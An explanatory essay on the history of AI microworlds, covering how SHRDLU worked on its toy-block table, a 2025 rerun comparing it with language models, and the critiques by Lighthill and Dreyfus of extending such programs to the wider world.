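# Why success in small artificial worlds made AI systems look more general than they were

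## What a microworld is and why AI researchers built them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a microworld is a small, simplified and fully specified domain in which researchers build a program and show what it can do. The best known is a simulated table with a few toy blocks on it. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) named the idea in the early 1970s, but the practice is older and broader than the name. A chessboard, a narrow medical specialty or a video game can serve the same purpose.

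Since the 1960s, programs in settings like these have held typed conversations about blocks, worked out the structure of chemical compounds and beaten world champions at board games. Many observers, and some of the builders, took these successes as signs of a much broader ability. Then the programs failed on tasks that looked only slightly different to a person. Explaining those failures requires separating what the program did from how much the setting simplified the task, which is hard to judge from the program's behavior alone.

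### Five terms and a table of blocks

The table of blocks shows how much a microworld's builder can leave out. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report* (1972) describes the version that Terry Winograd, a graduate student at their MIT laboratory, made for SHRDLU, his program for discussing the blocks in English. The table holds a box, some blocks and some pyramids. The objects come in five colours and three shapes, and they cannot rotate. A hand picks things up by moving over them and switching on a "magnet". The hand exists only as a picture on a screen, and nothing happens on the table unless the hand does it.

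This is a closed world, where everything that exists or can happen is on a list made in advance, and anything not on the list counts as false or impossible. A railway timetable works the same way; if no 3:15 train is listed, none runs. The list for the blocks table covers events as well as objects. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) gives the example of a wind-up toy car suddenly racing across the table, which could not happen there. A program in a closed world never has to check whether it has overlooked something.

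Brittleness is sudden failure just outside the prepared domain, usually without any sign that the program has left it. Winograd's table provided a small example. By his rule, an object rests on whatever lies directly below its centre of gravity. This works for towers, but a block laid across two uprights has a gap below its middle, so a stable bridge counts as unsupported. Minsky and Papert called the rule "an extreme simplification" and gave the bridge as their reason. How much such a flaw matters depends on where the program has to work. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) attributes brittleness to a lack of common sense to fall back on when expertise reaches its limits, but grants that this may not be critical for a chess program, whose world is only a board and its pieces.

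Transfer means keeping an ability when the task or the surroundings change. Patrick Winston, at the same laboratory, wrote a program that learned what a column is from six pictured scenes, three that showed columns and three that did not. After seeing columns of three blocks and then one of four, it concluded that a column can have any number of blocks. Recognising a column of nine blocks in another such scene would be a modest transfer. The experiment provides no evidence about a large transfer, such as recognising the columns of a bank in a photograph.

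Generality is the ability to handle many kinds of task, including kinds the builders did not prepare for. A young child has a good deal of it, but a program that T. G. Evans wrote in 1964 had none. It solved the geometric puzzles found in IQ tests (A is to B as C is to which of these?) about as well as fifteen-year-olds do, but it could solve only that kind of problem and did not get better with practice. A fifteen-year-old with the same score can also catch a bus and explain a joke. A person's score is a clue to their other abilities, but Evans's program had no other abilities.

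### The case for fairylands

AI researchers left so much out of microworlds for the same reason that physicists often simplify the world they study. Physicists learned a great deal about motion by thinking about frictionless planes, which do not exist, and adding friction later.

Minsky and Papert made the case with a story about an engineer analysing a physical system. He begins with what they call a fairy tale, in which the bodies are perfectly rigid, there is no friction, and the forces obey Hooke's law (a spring pulls back in proportion to its stretch). When he solves his equations, he gets the absurd result that the system offers infinite resistance to any disturbance at one particular frequency. He keeps the model because he has seen this kind of absurdity before and knows it means that the real system has an interesting resonance near that frequency. He then makes a second model, adding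 some damping and some coupling between the parts, and studies it only near that frequency. He knows that it is probably very bad at other frequencies, since it still treats the bodies as rigid, but he has reason to think the error is harmless in the range he cares about. He may now find two finite resonances close together, which explain the infinity in the first model. If he wants finer detail, he makes a third model.

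Each of the engineer's models is a microworld in their sense. They openly called a microworld a "fairyland" and wrote that almost any statement about one would be "literally false if asserted about the real world". They still thought such models were so important, in everyday thinking as much as in engineering, that they planned to put a large part of the laboratory's effort into building a collection of them.

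It's a good argument, but the engineer in the story relies mostly on knowledge that isn't in his models. He knows which results to distrust, what a given absurdity indicates and which model to try next. Minsky and Papert recognized this as a separate kind of knowledge, and they called it a central problem of AI to use simplified models "without being misled by their incompatibility with literal truth". A program that has only the blocks table has a simplified model but lacks the engineer's knowledge of how to use it.

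To move beyond these simplified worlds, they planned to build many microworlds and "knit them together". Each would be a small but complete problem solver, written transparently enough for other programs to use, and its simple solutions would serve as first plans for more sophisticated systems. Eventually the combined system would extend its own knowledge by reading, starting with stories from children's schoolbooks. Whether microworlds can be combined this way was long disputed, and the laboratory's own work with blocks already showed signs of difficulty. Winston's program learned that an arch is a prism-shaped body supported by two uprights that do not touch, but under Winograd's rule for support, the top of a typical arch is unsupported.

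Earlier AI researchers had also worked in small domains, such as puzzles, games and theorem proving, but Minsky and Papert thought blocks and children's stories "better suited" to studying vision, language and common sense. Their reason was a weakness they saw in theorem proving. A typical program took a set of statements, such as axioms from algebra or facts about pencils on desks and desks in houses, and tried to prove or disprove an assertion. It did a presentable job on a simple problem with a restricted set of statements, but ground to "an exponential stop" when its builders relaxed the restrictions. This is combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possibilities to consider as more elements are added. If ten steps are possible at every point, a proof six steps long is one of a million sequences. Each extra fact in the program's store can add to the ten, so the program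 could fail on an easy question because it had too many facts to search through.

One remedy was to use faster machines or better general-purpose search methods. Minsky and Papert leaned towards the other remedy, which was to find better ways of expressing and using particular knowledge, so that a program would waste less time on pointless steps. Blocks suited that aim because even picking one up involves space, support and the order in which to do things. Minsky and Papert classed chess programs with programs for algebra and chemistry as "logically deep but epistemologically narrow", meaning roughly that they do a lot of reasoning about very few sorts of thing. They hoped microworlds would give them experience with systems that were broader, if shallower.

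Microworld research did not break with games as cleanly as this suggests. Donahue (2021), in *Android Linguistics*, a history of AI's dealings with language, finds that chess served as a guiding metaphor for the whole microworld programme. He also traces the term back to two student projects, Winograd's blocks and Eugene Charniak's work on children's stories, and only the blocks were a closed world. In one of Charniak's stories, Janet needs money, gets her piggy bank, shakes it and finally gets a nickel. Readers infer that the nickel came out of the bank, although the story leaves out that step. To let a program draw the same conclusion, Charniak wrote a long paragraph listing what people know about piggy banks, including that it helps to hold them upside down and that silence when you shake one usually means it is empty. Such facts are common-sense knowledge, the everyday facts and reasoning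 that people use without stating them. The four lines about Janet drew on a great deal of this knowledge, while the blocks table required hardly any.

### Three claims that one success can seem to support

Suppose, then, that a program does well in a microworld. People have used such a success to support three different claims:

- The program works in its world.
- Its method will extend to larger worlds.
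- The program has general intelligence.

Showing that a program works in its world takes many varied trials there, preferably on tasks the builder did not pick. A rehearsed demonstration is weak evidence. Researchers still use toy blocks, and a recent study gives an idea of what decent evidence looks like. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), a paper on training language models to correct their own reasoning, uses 9,132 generated block-stacking problems, with 3 to 12 blocks and solutions of 3 to 39 actions, and sets aside 30% of them for testing. A high score on those test problems is good evidence that a system can rearrange blocks using the four permitted actions. It is not evidence of general intelligence, since the reference solutions came from Fast-Forward, a 2001 planning program that no one considers generally intelligent.

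Even a perfect record in a small world doesn't show whether a method will work in worlds where nobody has tried it. The AI researcher Steve Hanks described this problem in 1993, in a passage about Tileworld experiments that Cohen (1995) quotes in *Ecological Validity*. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal and reacts to the results) pushes tiles into holes. The agents had at most four basic actions, complete and free information, no indirect effects to reason about, and goals that hardly interfered with one another. Hanks wrote that their planning method was feasible "only because the testbed is so simple". To apply the results to anything richer, researchers need what he called an extensibility argument, which is a reason to believe that the features the test bed copies fairly realistically can be studied apart from the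 features it leaves out, so that the lessons still hold when the simplifications are removed.

The most direct way to support such an argument is to remove the simplifications and see whether the same method still works or the builder has to write a new one. The blocks might be allowed to rotate, the hand might drop things, and some blocks might be hidden behind others. Running time matters too, because a method that handles ten blocks in a second but takes a year to handle twenty has not extended in any useful sense. Minsky and Papert were confident that their ideas would extend, but they offered less support than Hanks would later ask for. After describing how Winston's programs learned and grouped structures made of blocks, they wrote that they could not imagine anyone believing the ideas were useful only for describing visual or mechanical structures. They may have been right, but more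 success with blocks could not have confirmed their expectation.

To show general intelligence, a system would have to succeed at many kinds of task that its builders did not prepare for, without being rebuilt between them. Minsky and Papert themselves wanted programs that would still work when the problem changed slightly, and they admitted that theirs usually needed "major revisions and redesign". Extending a method to much larger problems of the same kind would not be enough either, because a planner that could handle a million blocks would still have no information about piggy banks.

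*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) describes three responses to the early programs' repeated failures on cases their programmers had not anticipated. Some researchers narrowed the domain until they could write down all the relevant knowledge. Others tried to write down common sense itself. Some people took the programs as demonstrations of potential capabilities that were "not actually delivered". That amounts to moving, without new evidence, from the claim that a program works to the claim that its method will extend or that it is already intelligent. Separating these claims is also fairer to the builders, because a blocks program that is useless in a kitchen still works on blocks, and its failure counts only against people who promised more.

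Most of the historical examples fall into three groups. The toy-block programs of the years around 1970, most notably SHRDLU, worked in worlds that their own builders had invented. Expert systems, which flourished in the 1970s and 1980s, worked in real but narrow specialties. Stanford's DENDRAL, for example, interpreted chemists' mass-spectrometer readings. Game-playing programs, first for chess and Go and later for Atari video games, worked in worlds that other people had designed for human players, with fixed rules and a clear winner or score.

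## How SHRDLU understood English about toy blocks

SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd, could discuss toy blocks in English and rearrange them on request. Winograd wrote it between 1968 and 1970 as his doctoral project and named it after a sequence of keys on old typesetting machines. Its success depended on both the program and the tabletop world of blocks, and Winograd described each in enough detail for a reader to distinguish their contributions.

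The American government had paid for a great deal of research on translation by computer, and in 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that the effort had failed. Winograd started from this failure, which *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) attributes to the computer's lack of knowledge about the subject of the text. Suppose city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence". A translator working into French has to choose a masculine or a feminine word for "they", and chooses the masculine because "they" refers to the councilmen. If the sentence ends "because they advocated revolution", the translator chooses the feminine because "they" now refers to the women. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the choice depends on knowing what councilmen are usually like.

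A program needs to know about its subject, but nobody could write down everything a person knows. Winograd's solution, in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, was "picking a tiny bit of the world to talk about" and giving the program deep knowledge of it. He chose a robot with blocks mainly for the variety of conversation it allowed. A person can give a robot orders, ask it where things are or what it did earlier and why, and tell it new facts.

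### The parts of the program

SHRDLU's knowledge of the table began with a list of simple facts. In a slightly tidied notation, `(IS B1 BLOCK)` means that the object named B1 is a block, `(COLOR-OF B1 RED)` that it is red, and `(SUPPORT B1 B2)` that B2 rests on it. The list left out whatever the program could work out when it needed to. It held each object's dimensions, for example, but no comparisons between objects. To decide which of two objects was bigger, the program added up the length, width and height of each. By that rule a rod measuring 10 by 1 by 1 is bigger than a cube measuring 3 by 3 by 3, though the cube has nearly three times the volume. (Winograd noted that he could easily change the rule to match human judgment better.)

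SHRDLU stored general knowledge about blocks as small programs in PLANNER, a language Carl Hewitt had designed for working towards goals. One of these programs clears the top of a block. It checks whether the block supports anything, and if so, it sets a new goal of getting rid of that object, then checks again. Once the block supports nothing, the program records in the list of facts that its top is clear. A separate program gets rid of an object by trying to put it on the table and, if that fails, on anything else. Whenever an attempt fails, PLANNER backs up to the last point where it had a choice and tries the next option.

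PLANNER proved facts the same way it planned moves. To show that some red object supports a pyramid, it checked the objects one at a time until it found one that passed both tests or had tried them all.

The parser, the part of the program that analysed sentences, worked mostly from left to right. It looked for phrases that do a particular job in conveying meaning, such as a noun group, which describes an object, or a clause, which describes an event or a relationship. Winograd wrote the grammar as a set of programs, so an awkward word could have its own routine. When the parser reached "and", it ran a routine that looked for another phrase like the one it had just finished. In "the giraffe ate the apples and peaches", the routine looked for a second noun. In "the giraffe ate the apples and drank the vodka", it had to go back further and look for a second verb with its object.

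About a dozen other programs turned these phrases into PLANNER programs. The phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid" became a procedure with five goals: find a block, check that it is red, check that its sides are equal, find a pyramid, and check that the block supports the pyramid. In SHRDLU, this procedure was the phrase's meaning. SHRDLU could run it to find a cube that someone wanted moved, to answer a question, or to test whether a particular object fitted the description.

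Many words have several meanings. If four words in a sentence have three meanings each, the sentence has 81 possible readings. SHRDLU ruled out most of these using rough categories attached to the words. A box "contains" a pyramid that is inside it, while a stack "contains" a cube that is one of its parts, and the program chose between the two meanings by checking whether the subject was a container or a construction. It used the same categories to answer the question "can the table pick up blocks?" Picking up requires an animate subject and the dictionary classed tables as inanimate, so SHRDLU replied that the table could not.

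These parts worked together while SHRDLU was still parsing a sentence. When the parser had built a plausible phrase, it could call the meaning programs to check whether the phrase made sense, and they could use PLANNER to check it against the blocks on the table. Winograd focused mainly on this interaction. Earlier projects had mostly studied grammar or meaning separately, and he thought language works through the connection between them.

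SHRDLU also kept two kinds of memory. For the conversation, it stored details of the previous sentence and when anyone had last mentioned each object. For its own actions, it stored the main events, each with a starting time, an ending time and a reason, which was the goal the event directly served. In the best-known part of Winograd's sample conversation, he asks why the program picked up a green pyramid and then keeps asking why. SHRDLU answers in turn that it did so to get rid of the pyramid, to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, and to build the stack he had requested. At the top of this chain of goals, it finds a symbol that marks a goal as coming from the user, and it types "because you asked me to".

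### One command from start to finish

Early in the conversation, Winograd has the program pick up a big red block. He then tells it to "find a block which is taller than the one you are holding" and to "put it into the box".

The dictionary holds only root forms, so the program strips "taller" to "tall" and "holding" to "hold". The parser recognises that the command has two halves. The first half contains a noun group with other descriptions nested inside it, and the program has to work out the innermost one, "the one you are holding", before it can interpret the rest. A routine for "one" looks back for a noun that the word could be replacing and finds "block". "The" indicates that the speaker has a particular object in mind. SHRDLU's list of facts shows the hand grasping only one object, the big red block, so the program takes the phrase to mean that block.

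The noun group now comes down to two goals. If the red block's name is B2, they look roughly like this:

```
(GOAL (IS ?X BLOCK))
(GOAL (MORE HEIGHT ?X B2))
```

Here `?X` stands for an object that PLANNER has yet to find. PLANNER compares the other blocks' heights with the red block's, one at a time, until it finds a taller one, which is blue.

In the second half of the command, "it" could mean either the blue block or the red one SHRDLU is holding. SHRDLU chooses the blue block and types out its assumption for the user. The choice fits a rule of thumb Winograd describes, that a pronoun is much more likely to refer to a main part of a sentence than to something nested inside a phrase.

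Then the program plans its movements. It can't put the blue block into the box without grasping it, and it can't grasp it until the hand is empty. Winograd traces a case just like this one, in which the hand is holding one object and needs another. While the program works out how to put the red block down, its unfinished goals form a stack, and each goal serves the one above it:

```
GRASP the blue block
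  GET-RID-OF the red block
    PUTON: red block onto the table
      PUT: red block at (453, 201, 0)
        MOVEHAND to (553, 301, 100)
```

The positions come from Winograd's example. A separate routine has used the sizes and locations of all the objects to find an empty patch of table at the first position. The hand's target is 100 units further along each axis because the hand must end up over the middle of the block's top.

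Next the program makes sure that nothing is sitting on the blue block, since the hand grips from above. If something were on it, the program would have to grasp that object first, so the grasping program would call itself. In the rest of the plan, the hand moves to the blue block, switches on its magnet, carries the block to a free space in the box and switches the magnet off. The program works out the entire plan before anything moves. If it had planned to put the red block somewhere that later turned out to be in the way, it would back up and choose another spot. The finished plan uses only three kinds of instruction: move the hand, grasp and let go.

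SHRDLU carries out the plan on the screen and types "OK". When Winograd asks what the box contains, the program names the blue pyramid and the blue block.

### What the table supplied

In his note *Problems with the Blocks World*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy starts with a group of people who build a house together and share the investment, the work and the proceeds, and he asks for a robot that could join them. Such a robot would need motives, such as a wish to spend no more than six months on the job. McCarthy then simplifies the task step by step until he reaches the blocks-world problem that researchers had solved.

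SHRDLU's table had gone through nearly all of those simplifications before the program ran. The main ones were:

- SHRDLU began with a complete and error-free description of the scene. Winograd wrote of a robot with an eye, but the program had no camera and did no seeing. Its list of facts already held every object's shape, size, colour and position, and the display routine drew the picture on the screen from that list. The list could not be wrong about the table, because the table did not exist apart from it.
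- The blocks never rotated, so three numbers gave an object's position and another three its size. Nothing slipped or fell either. To grasp an object, the program only had to mark it as moving along with the hand.
- Each object had a single supporter, under the centre-of-gravity rule that also ruled out bridges. A question about what held up a pyramid therefore had one answer.
- With only five colours and three shapes to cover, Winograd could describe the objects, and everything the robot did with them, in a vocabulary of about 200 words.
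- Nobody but the robot could move anything. SHRDLU's clock advanced only when something moved, and its log of its own movements was a full history of the world.

SHRDLU's record of its own moves accounts for some of its most impressive answers. Late in the conversation, Winograd asks what the red cube supported before the program started to clean it off, and SHRDLU correctly names the green pyramid. The program recorded where each object went every time the hand moved one, so it could reconstruct any earlier arrangement without storing old pictures of the table. If anything other than the hand had been able to move the objects, the same method would have produced wrong answers with no warning.

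The scene on the table also took up little of the computer's memory. Winograd lists 22,500 units for knowledge of English, 16,500 for knowledge of the subject (including the dictionary) and 2,500 for the scene.

### Settling a meaning by proof

The table's limited contents also helped SHRDLU interpret ambiguous commands. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two grammatical readings. Either the blue pyramid is on a block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU's parser first tries "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase. Before reading further, the program searches for a blue pyramid resting on a block and finds none. The parser then takes "the blue pyramid" on its own and reads the rest of the sentence as where to put it.

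The failed search is a valid proof because the list includes every object on the table and what each one rests on. If someone in a kitchen asks a robot to put the cup on the tray in the cupboard, and the robot can't see a cup on a tray, the cup may be behind the kettle, or the camera may have mistaken it for a bowl. The robot would have to weigh the chance that it had missed something against the chance that the speaker wanted the cup put on a tray that is in the cupboard, a kind of judgment SHRDLU never had to make.

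SHRDLU also uses the conversation to work out what a question refers to. Winograd asks, "does the shortest thing the tallest pyramid's support supports support anything green?" and SHRDLU answers that it supports the green pyramid. He then asks what colour "it" is, which could mean the pyramid or the short thing underneath. The program can test a reading by checking whether the user could already answer the question from what had already been said. SHRDLU has just called the pyramid green, so it rules the pyramid out, states its assumption and answers that the short thing is red. If Winograd had asked about size instead, SHRDLU would have picked the pyramid.

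That reasoning is sound for a table with five colours, where "green" fully describes a green object's colour. In a paint shop that sells olive, lime and bottle green, a customer might reasonably ask what colour the green one is. The check also relies on users asking questions only to find things out, but teachers and lawyers often ask for other reasons.

SHRDLU couldn't always resolve an ambiguous phrase by checking the blocks on the table. When Winograd asked how many things were "on top of green cubes", the phrase could mean directly on the cubes or anywhere above them. Both readings made sense, so the program asked him which one he meant.

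Winograd knew how little of ordinary conversation works like this. In his later account, he imagines a speaker who says he dropped a bottle of Coke on the table "and it broke". "It" means the table if the speaker is looking for the tool box, and the bottle if he is looking for furniture polish. A listener works this out by knowing that tools can't mend a bottle and that people don't polish a table that has just broken, and by considering why the speaker mentioned the accident. Searching a list of objects and their positions wouldn't help. Winograd wrote that SHRDLU's rules of thumb "touch only the tiniest bit of the relevant knowledge".

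### How Winograd made the demonstration, and a rerun in 2025

Winograd prepared the published conversation with great care, though its more than forty inputs read like a spontaneous chat with the program. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991), he recalled working through it "line by line". He said that a question that wasn't in the dialogue had some chance of getting an answer, and that one reasonably close in form and content would probably work. But he never tried to get the program to the point where he could hand it to somebody else to move blocks around. The pressure was "for something you could demo", and he thought that AI as a whole had suffered a lot from it.

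In his 1971 report, Winograd wrote that a person who knew nothing about SHRDLU should be able to type any reasonable sentence within its vocabulary and expect the program to understand it. That was a sensible goal for a grammar, but a conversation written by the programmer himself can't show whether the grammar met it, however varied the sentences are.

People who saw SHRDLU at MIT disagree about how well it ran. *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page that gathers surviving code and recollections, quotes Dave McDonald, Winograd's first research student, as saying that the original "ran like a top and never broke". Henry Baker remembered it crashing "a lot", and Vaughan Pratt could not get it to respond sensibly in 1974. Timing may explain some of the conflict, because McDonald also recalled that the program gradually stopped working as the laboratory changed the computer's operating system.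 He remembered that Winograd, in the rush before his thesis defence, made some corrections directly in the running program and never copied them back into the source code, so the surviving code is not quite the program that Winograd demonstrated.

In December 2025, Hesse gave five systems the inputs from the classic conversation and scored their responses out of 41 (*SHRDLU*, 2025). One was TWDEMO, a surviving demonstration program that replays recorded dialogue and block movements. Another was SHRDLU's surviving source code, which students in Missouri had translated into a modern version of its programming language. The other three were OpenAI language models. Hesse gave the models an exact written description of the table and the same three actions that SHRDLU had, so, like SHRDLU, they didn't have to see anything.

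| System | Score out of 41 | Cost | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWDEMO (replayed script) | 40 | unknown | unknown |
| Port of the surviving source | 13 | about zero | about zero |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | $0.16 | 24 minutes |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | $15.69 | 1 hour 14 minutes |
| GPT-5-pro | 38 | $94.96 | 5 hours 26 minutes |

TWDEMO, a recording, got the best score on the scripted questions even though it can't answer any others, which is a good reason not to judge flexibility by a fixed and famous list of inputs. The language models may have had a milder form of the same advantage, since the conversation has been on the web for years and could easily have been in their training data. GPT-5-pro's score of 38 still suggests that a general-purpose model could handle nearly all of the conversation without being built for blocks. But it took roughly eight minutes per request, while Winograd reported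 5 to 20 seconds per sentence for SHRDLU on 1970 hardware.

The port's score of 13 is a poor guide to the original program. Hesse had to fix some crashes before the port would run, and suspected that the students had started from a faulty version of the source. *SHRDLU resurrection* reports that the port accepts many reasonable variations on the classic sentences but is easy to crash. It rejects the request to stack up several blocks unless the user omits "will you please", and even then it stacks only two of them. The scores are also rough. Hesse ran each system once and called the scoring "a bit ad-hoc", partly because putting one block in a different place could leave a system with a different arrangement of blocks for the rest of the conversation. The gap between 13 and 38 is probably meaningful, but the gap between 38 and 40 may not be.

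### What SHRDLU achieved and what Winograd claimed

SHRDLU did compute its answers, even though Winograd had carefully prepared the conversation. By contrast, ELIZA, a program from a few years earlier that imitated a psychotherapist, rearranged the user's words and reacted to a few key ones. If someone mentioned their mother, it could ask to hear more about their family, but it had no information about families. Winograd placed ELIZA among the programs that perform impressively because their builders have severely restricted the kind of understanding they attempt. SHRDLU had a restricted subject, but within it the program connected words to objects, actions and reasons.

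SHRDLU's handling of a new word is probably the best example of how it understood English. Winograd types a question about a "steeple", and SHRDLU interrupts to report that it doesn't know the word. He defines a steeple as a stack that contains two green cubes and a pyramid. SHRDLU then answers that there are no steeples on the table, and when he tells it to build one, it clears off a green cube and stacks the parts. The one-sentence definition was enough for SHRDLU to recognise a new kind of object and plan how to make one.

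Even so, SHRDLU's knowledge had odd gaps. When Winograd asked whether a pyramid can be supported by a block, it found an example on the table and said yes. When he asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it found no example and answered that it didn't know. He then told it to stack up two pyramids, and it tried and reported that it couldn't. The answer to his earlier question was implicit in its programs for moving things, but SHRDLU couldn't examine those programs.

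Winograd was fairly cautious about comparing SHRDLU to people but bolder about how widely its methods could apply. According to *Winograd's SHRDLU*, a course summary of his 1972 paper for psychologists, he did not offer the program as a simulation of the human mind, though it used important ideas about how people handle grammar, meaning and problems. In his 1971 report, he wrote that the language programs "do not depend on any special subject matter" and had already been adapted to other uses. He thought the techniques might also help with vision, mathematics and game playing, and he expected that researchers would some day combine all of these in computers that understand what people tell them.

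Winograd was claiming that his method would extend to other subjects, and the program's design gave him some grounds for this. He had kept the grammar separate from the knowledge of blocks, so a new subject would need a new dictionary, a new list of facts and a new set of PLANNER programs, but not a new grammar. As a graduate student, he could write the dictionary, facts and programs for the blocks table by himself without leaving out anything the program needed, because he had also decided what the table contained. The Lighthill report, a British review of AI, soon argued that combinatorial explosion would defeat any attempt to apply the same methods to a much wider subject. Winograd's own efforts to take SHRDLU beyond microworlds eventually made him a critic of the approach.

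## Why small worlds did not join up into a large one

Winograd expected his methods to work for other subjects, and several people soon tried to extend SHRDLU with new elements, rules and features. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, quotes a 1973 grant proposal in which Minsky and Papert reported that this work "has not gone very far". They blamed the complicated details of the original program. Two years later, MIT researchers wrote in a proposal that extending this kind of ability to larger worlds had not been straightforward.

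Complicated code might explain why one program stalled, but programmers can rewrite it. Two critics offered more general explanations. James Lighthill, a British mathematician, thought a larger world would contain too many combinations for such programs to search. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher, thought everyday life isn't made of separable pieces like the blocks table, so no collection of microworlds could reproduce it.

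### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) for Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving more and more applications for AI grants and wanted an outsider's opinion. He was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading about AI and consulting researchers. The Council published his report in 1973, and the British government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research at most universities.

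Lighthill found respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He was much harder on what he called "building robots", which included programs for solving problems about imaginary blocks. He singled out a general cause of disappointment, combinatorial explosion, which gets worse as a program's store of knowledge grows. In theorem proving, it quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. Programs that learned to recognise words from more and more speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. The builders of the problem-solving programs that did work had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem.

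Winograd's thesis had made some researchers more optimistic, so Lighthill added a postscript about it. He admired the thesis and thought it had set a new direction for the study of how people use language. But he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been only just enough for a slow conversation about a tabletop. The tabletop was also restricted enough for SHRDLU to settle ambiguous sentences by proof. He wrote that extending the methods to a much wider subject "would be opposed violently by the combinatorial explosion".

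Lighthill gave no figures for this, but blocks can illustrate it. Suppose the blocks are all the same size, each has its own label, and the table has room for all of them. Three blocks can stand separately (1 way), as a tower of two beside a single block (6 ways) or as a tower of three (6 ways), which makes 13 arrangements.

To count the arrangements of any number of blocks, n, imagine lining them all up in a row and cutting the row into k pieces, each of which becomes a tower. There are n! possible rows (n! means n × (n − 1) × ... × 1). The row has n − 1 gaps, and C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose where to cut. The order of the towers on the table doesn't matter, so the count for k towers has to be divided by k!. Adding up the results for every possible number of towers gives the total:

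```
arrangements = sum for k = 1 to n of  C(n-1, k-1) × n! / k!
```

| Blocks | Possible arrangements | Moves needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 501 | 10 |
| 10 | 58,941,091 | 20 |
| 20 | about 330 billion billion | 40 |

A computer that checked a billion arrangements a second would take less than a tenth of a second to check every arrangement of ten blocks, but about 10,000 years for twenty.

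The last column of the table comes from a rule that needs no search. The rule is to take the towers apart from the top, putting every block on the tabletop, and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Each block moves at most twice, so n blocks take at most 2n moves. The rule always works, though it can waste moves by dismantling towers that were already correct.

The rule for stacking blocks works because the table always has room for another block, moving a block never damages it, and any move can be undone. On a crowded table, the rule's first step might be impossible. A cook who has oversalted the soup can't take the salt back out. Because the rule depends on facts about blocks and the table, a programmer who moves on to cooking has to find different rules.

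Combinatorial explosion is a serious problem for a program that searches blindly, but someone who knows a domain well can often find a way around it. In his 1974 reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill had treated the explosion as a fairly recent discovery. He wrote that AI researchers had known about it from the beginning and usually used "heuristic" to mean a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems. But he thought Lighthill had missed how hard it was to represent knowledge of the world in a program at all. Most AI researchers believed they needed more progress on that before programs could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

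McCarthy also had a good answer to Lighthill's praise for automatic aircraft landing systems, which conventional engineers had built without AI. He pointed out that these systems received radio signals giving the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway that was guaranteed to be clear. The airport simplified their task much as the table simplified SHRDLU's. AI would be necessary, he argued, for landing on an unprepared dirt strip, where the system would have to tell the strip from a road and watch out for cows and potholes.

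Work on line drawings at MIT provides better evidence that combinatorial explosion wasn't the whole problem. Adolfo Guzman had written a program that looked at drawings of flat-sided solids and identified which regions belonged to the same object. It relied on eight types of corner, such as an L, a T or an arrow, and couldn't handle shadows. David Waltz added three more types, which let a program tell whether a line was a shadow, a crack or the edge of an object. His program had a table of the few thousand ways lines can physically meet, and it repeatedly threw out combinations that conflicted with their neighbours. Winston, whose own program had learned about columns and arches, remarked that this took no deep problem-solving effort.

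Waltz had brought the combinatorial explosion under control and extended the earlier work, but only for flat-sided objects. Dreyfus points out that the techniques relied on straight lines meeting at corners, so they did not work for scenes of curved objects. Winston himself later wrote that understanding the real world would require a different set of basic elements. These limits suggest that combinatorial explosion was not the only obstacle.

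### Dreyfus on what a microworld leaves out

Minsky and Papert had planned to build many microworlds and combine them. Dreyfus argued against this plan in a 1979 introduction, reprinted in his 1992 book, and returned to the subject in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (1981). He accepted that physicists can learn from simplified systems, since the same laws presumably govern simple and complicated systems, but he saw no reason to think that everyday life works this way.

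He and his brother Stuart, a professor of operations research, later made the point by distinguishing a "universe" from a "world". Their paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* defines a universe as a set of related facts, and a world as an organised body of objects, purposes, skills and practices that gives human activities their meaning. The worlds of business and the theatre, for example, are not self-contained. Someone who learns to run a theatre already knows about money, boredom, embarrassment and waiting in line. The brothers described such worlds as "local elaborations" of the common-sense world that everyone shares. Microworlds leave out that shared background, and combining them does not restore it.

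Winograd, for example, told SHRDLU that he owned the blocks that were not red but nothing that supported a pyramid. When he asked whether he owned the box, which had a pyramid in it, SHRDLU correctly answered no. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, denied that SHRDLU understood ownership, because it only checked whether an object carried the label "owned". Simon wanted it to be able to remember how it had acquired a box, look for a receipt, or respond differently to a request to move someone else's property. Those abilities would require knowledge of buying, lending, theft and permission, which SHRDLU's world of blocks did not include.

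Minsky and Papert knew that everyday subjects spread out like this. In one of their examples, a girl called Janet tells another child that his ball isn't very good and offers him her lollipop for it. To understand the offer, they wrote, a program would need to know about time, people, persuading, pretending, bargaining and stealing, and how to compare the value of a food with that of a toy. They listed many more topics and granted that the list seemed endless at first, but insisted that it was "only large". They predicted that new concepts would gradually become harder to find and less necessary.

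Dreyfus called this belief "totally unjustified". The dispute is about whether the list of necessary concepts eventually stops growing. If it does, a large enough team could finish writing down common sense, but the team will never finish if each new topic keeps bringing in others. Nobody had made a large attempt, so neither side had evidence from one.

Papert had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers on AI, from 1965 to 1967, in a scathing draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). In it, Papert reports that Dreyfus, who had written dismissively about chess programs, had lost a game to one at MIT. The memo came too early to answer Dreyfus's case against microworlds, but several of its arguments apply.

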